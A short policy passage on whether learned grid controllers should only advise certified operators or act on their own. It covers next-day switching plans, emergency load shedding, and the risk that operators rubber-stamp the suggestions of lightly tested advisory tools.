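### Confining controllers to advice

The cautious alternative is to let learned controllers advise operators but not act. This fits existing rules best, because a certified operator stays responsible and no regulator has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. Operators have time to check next-day switching plans, so there is little reason to let the controller act on its own there.

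The case for limiting learned controllers to advice is weaker for emergency load shedding, which leaves no time for review. Under that limit, conventional relays would handle the shedding. That is reasonable unless a learned controller clearly outperforms them in tests that use the relays' real settings.

Advisory tools can also receive too little scrutiny. Under the Commission's draft examples, many tools that only inform operators would not have to meet the high-risk requirements, including the duty to test against thresholds set in advance. If busy operators then approve nearly everything such a tool suggests, it has almost as much influence as an automatic controller but has undergone fewer tests. Regulators could partly address this by asking companies to measure how often operators catch bad suggestions, and by applying the stricter rules where that rate is low.
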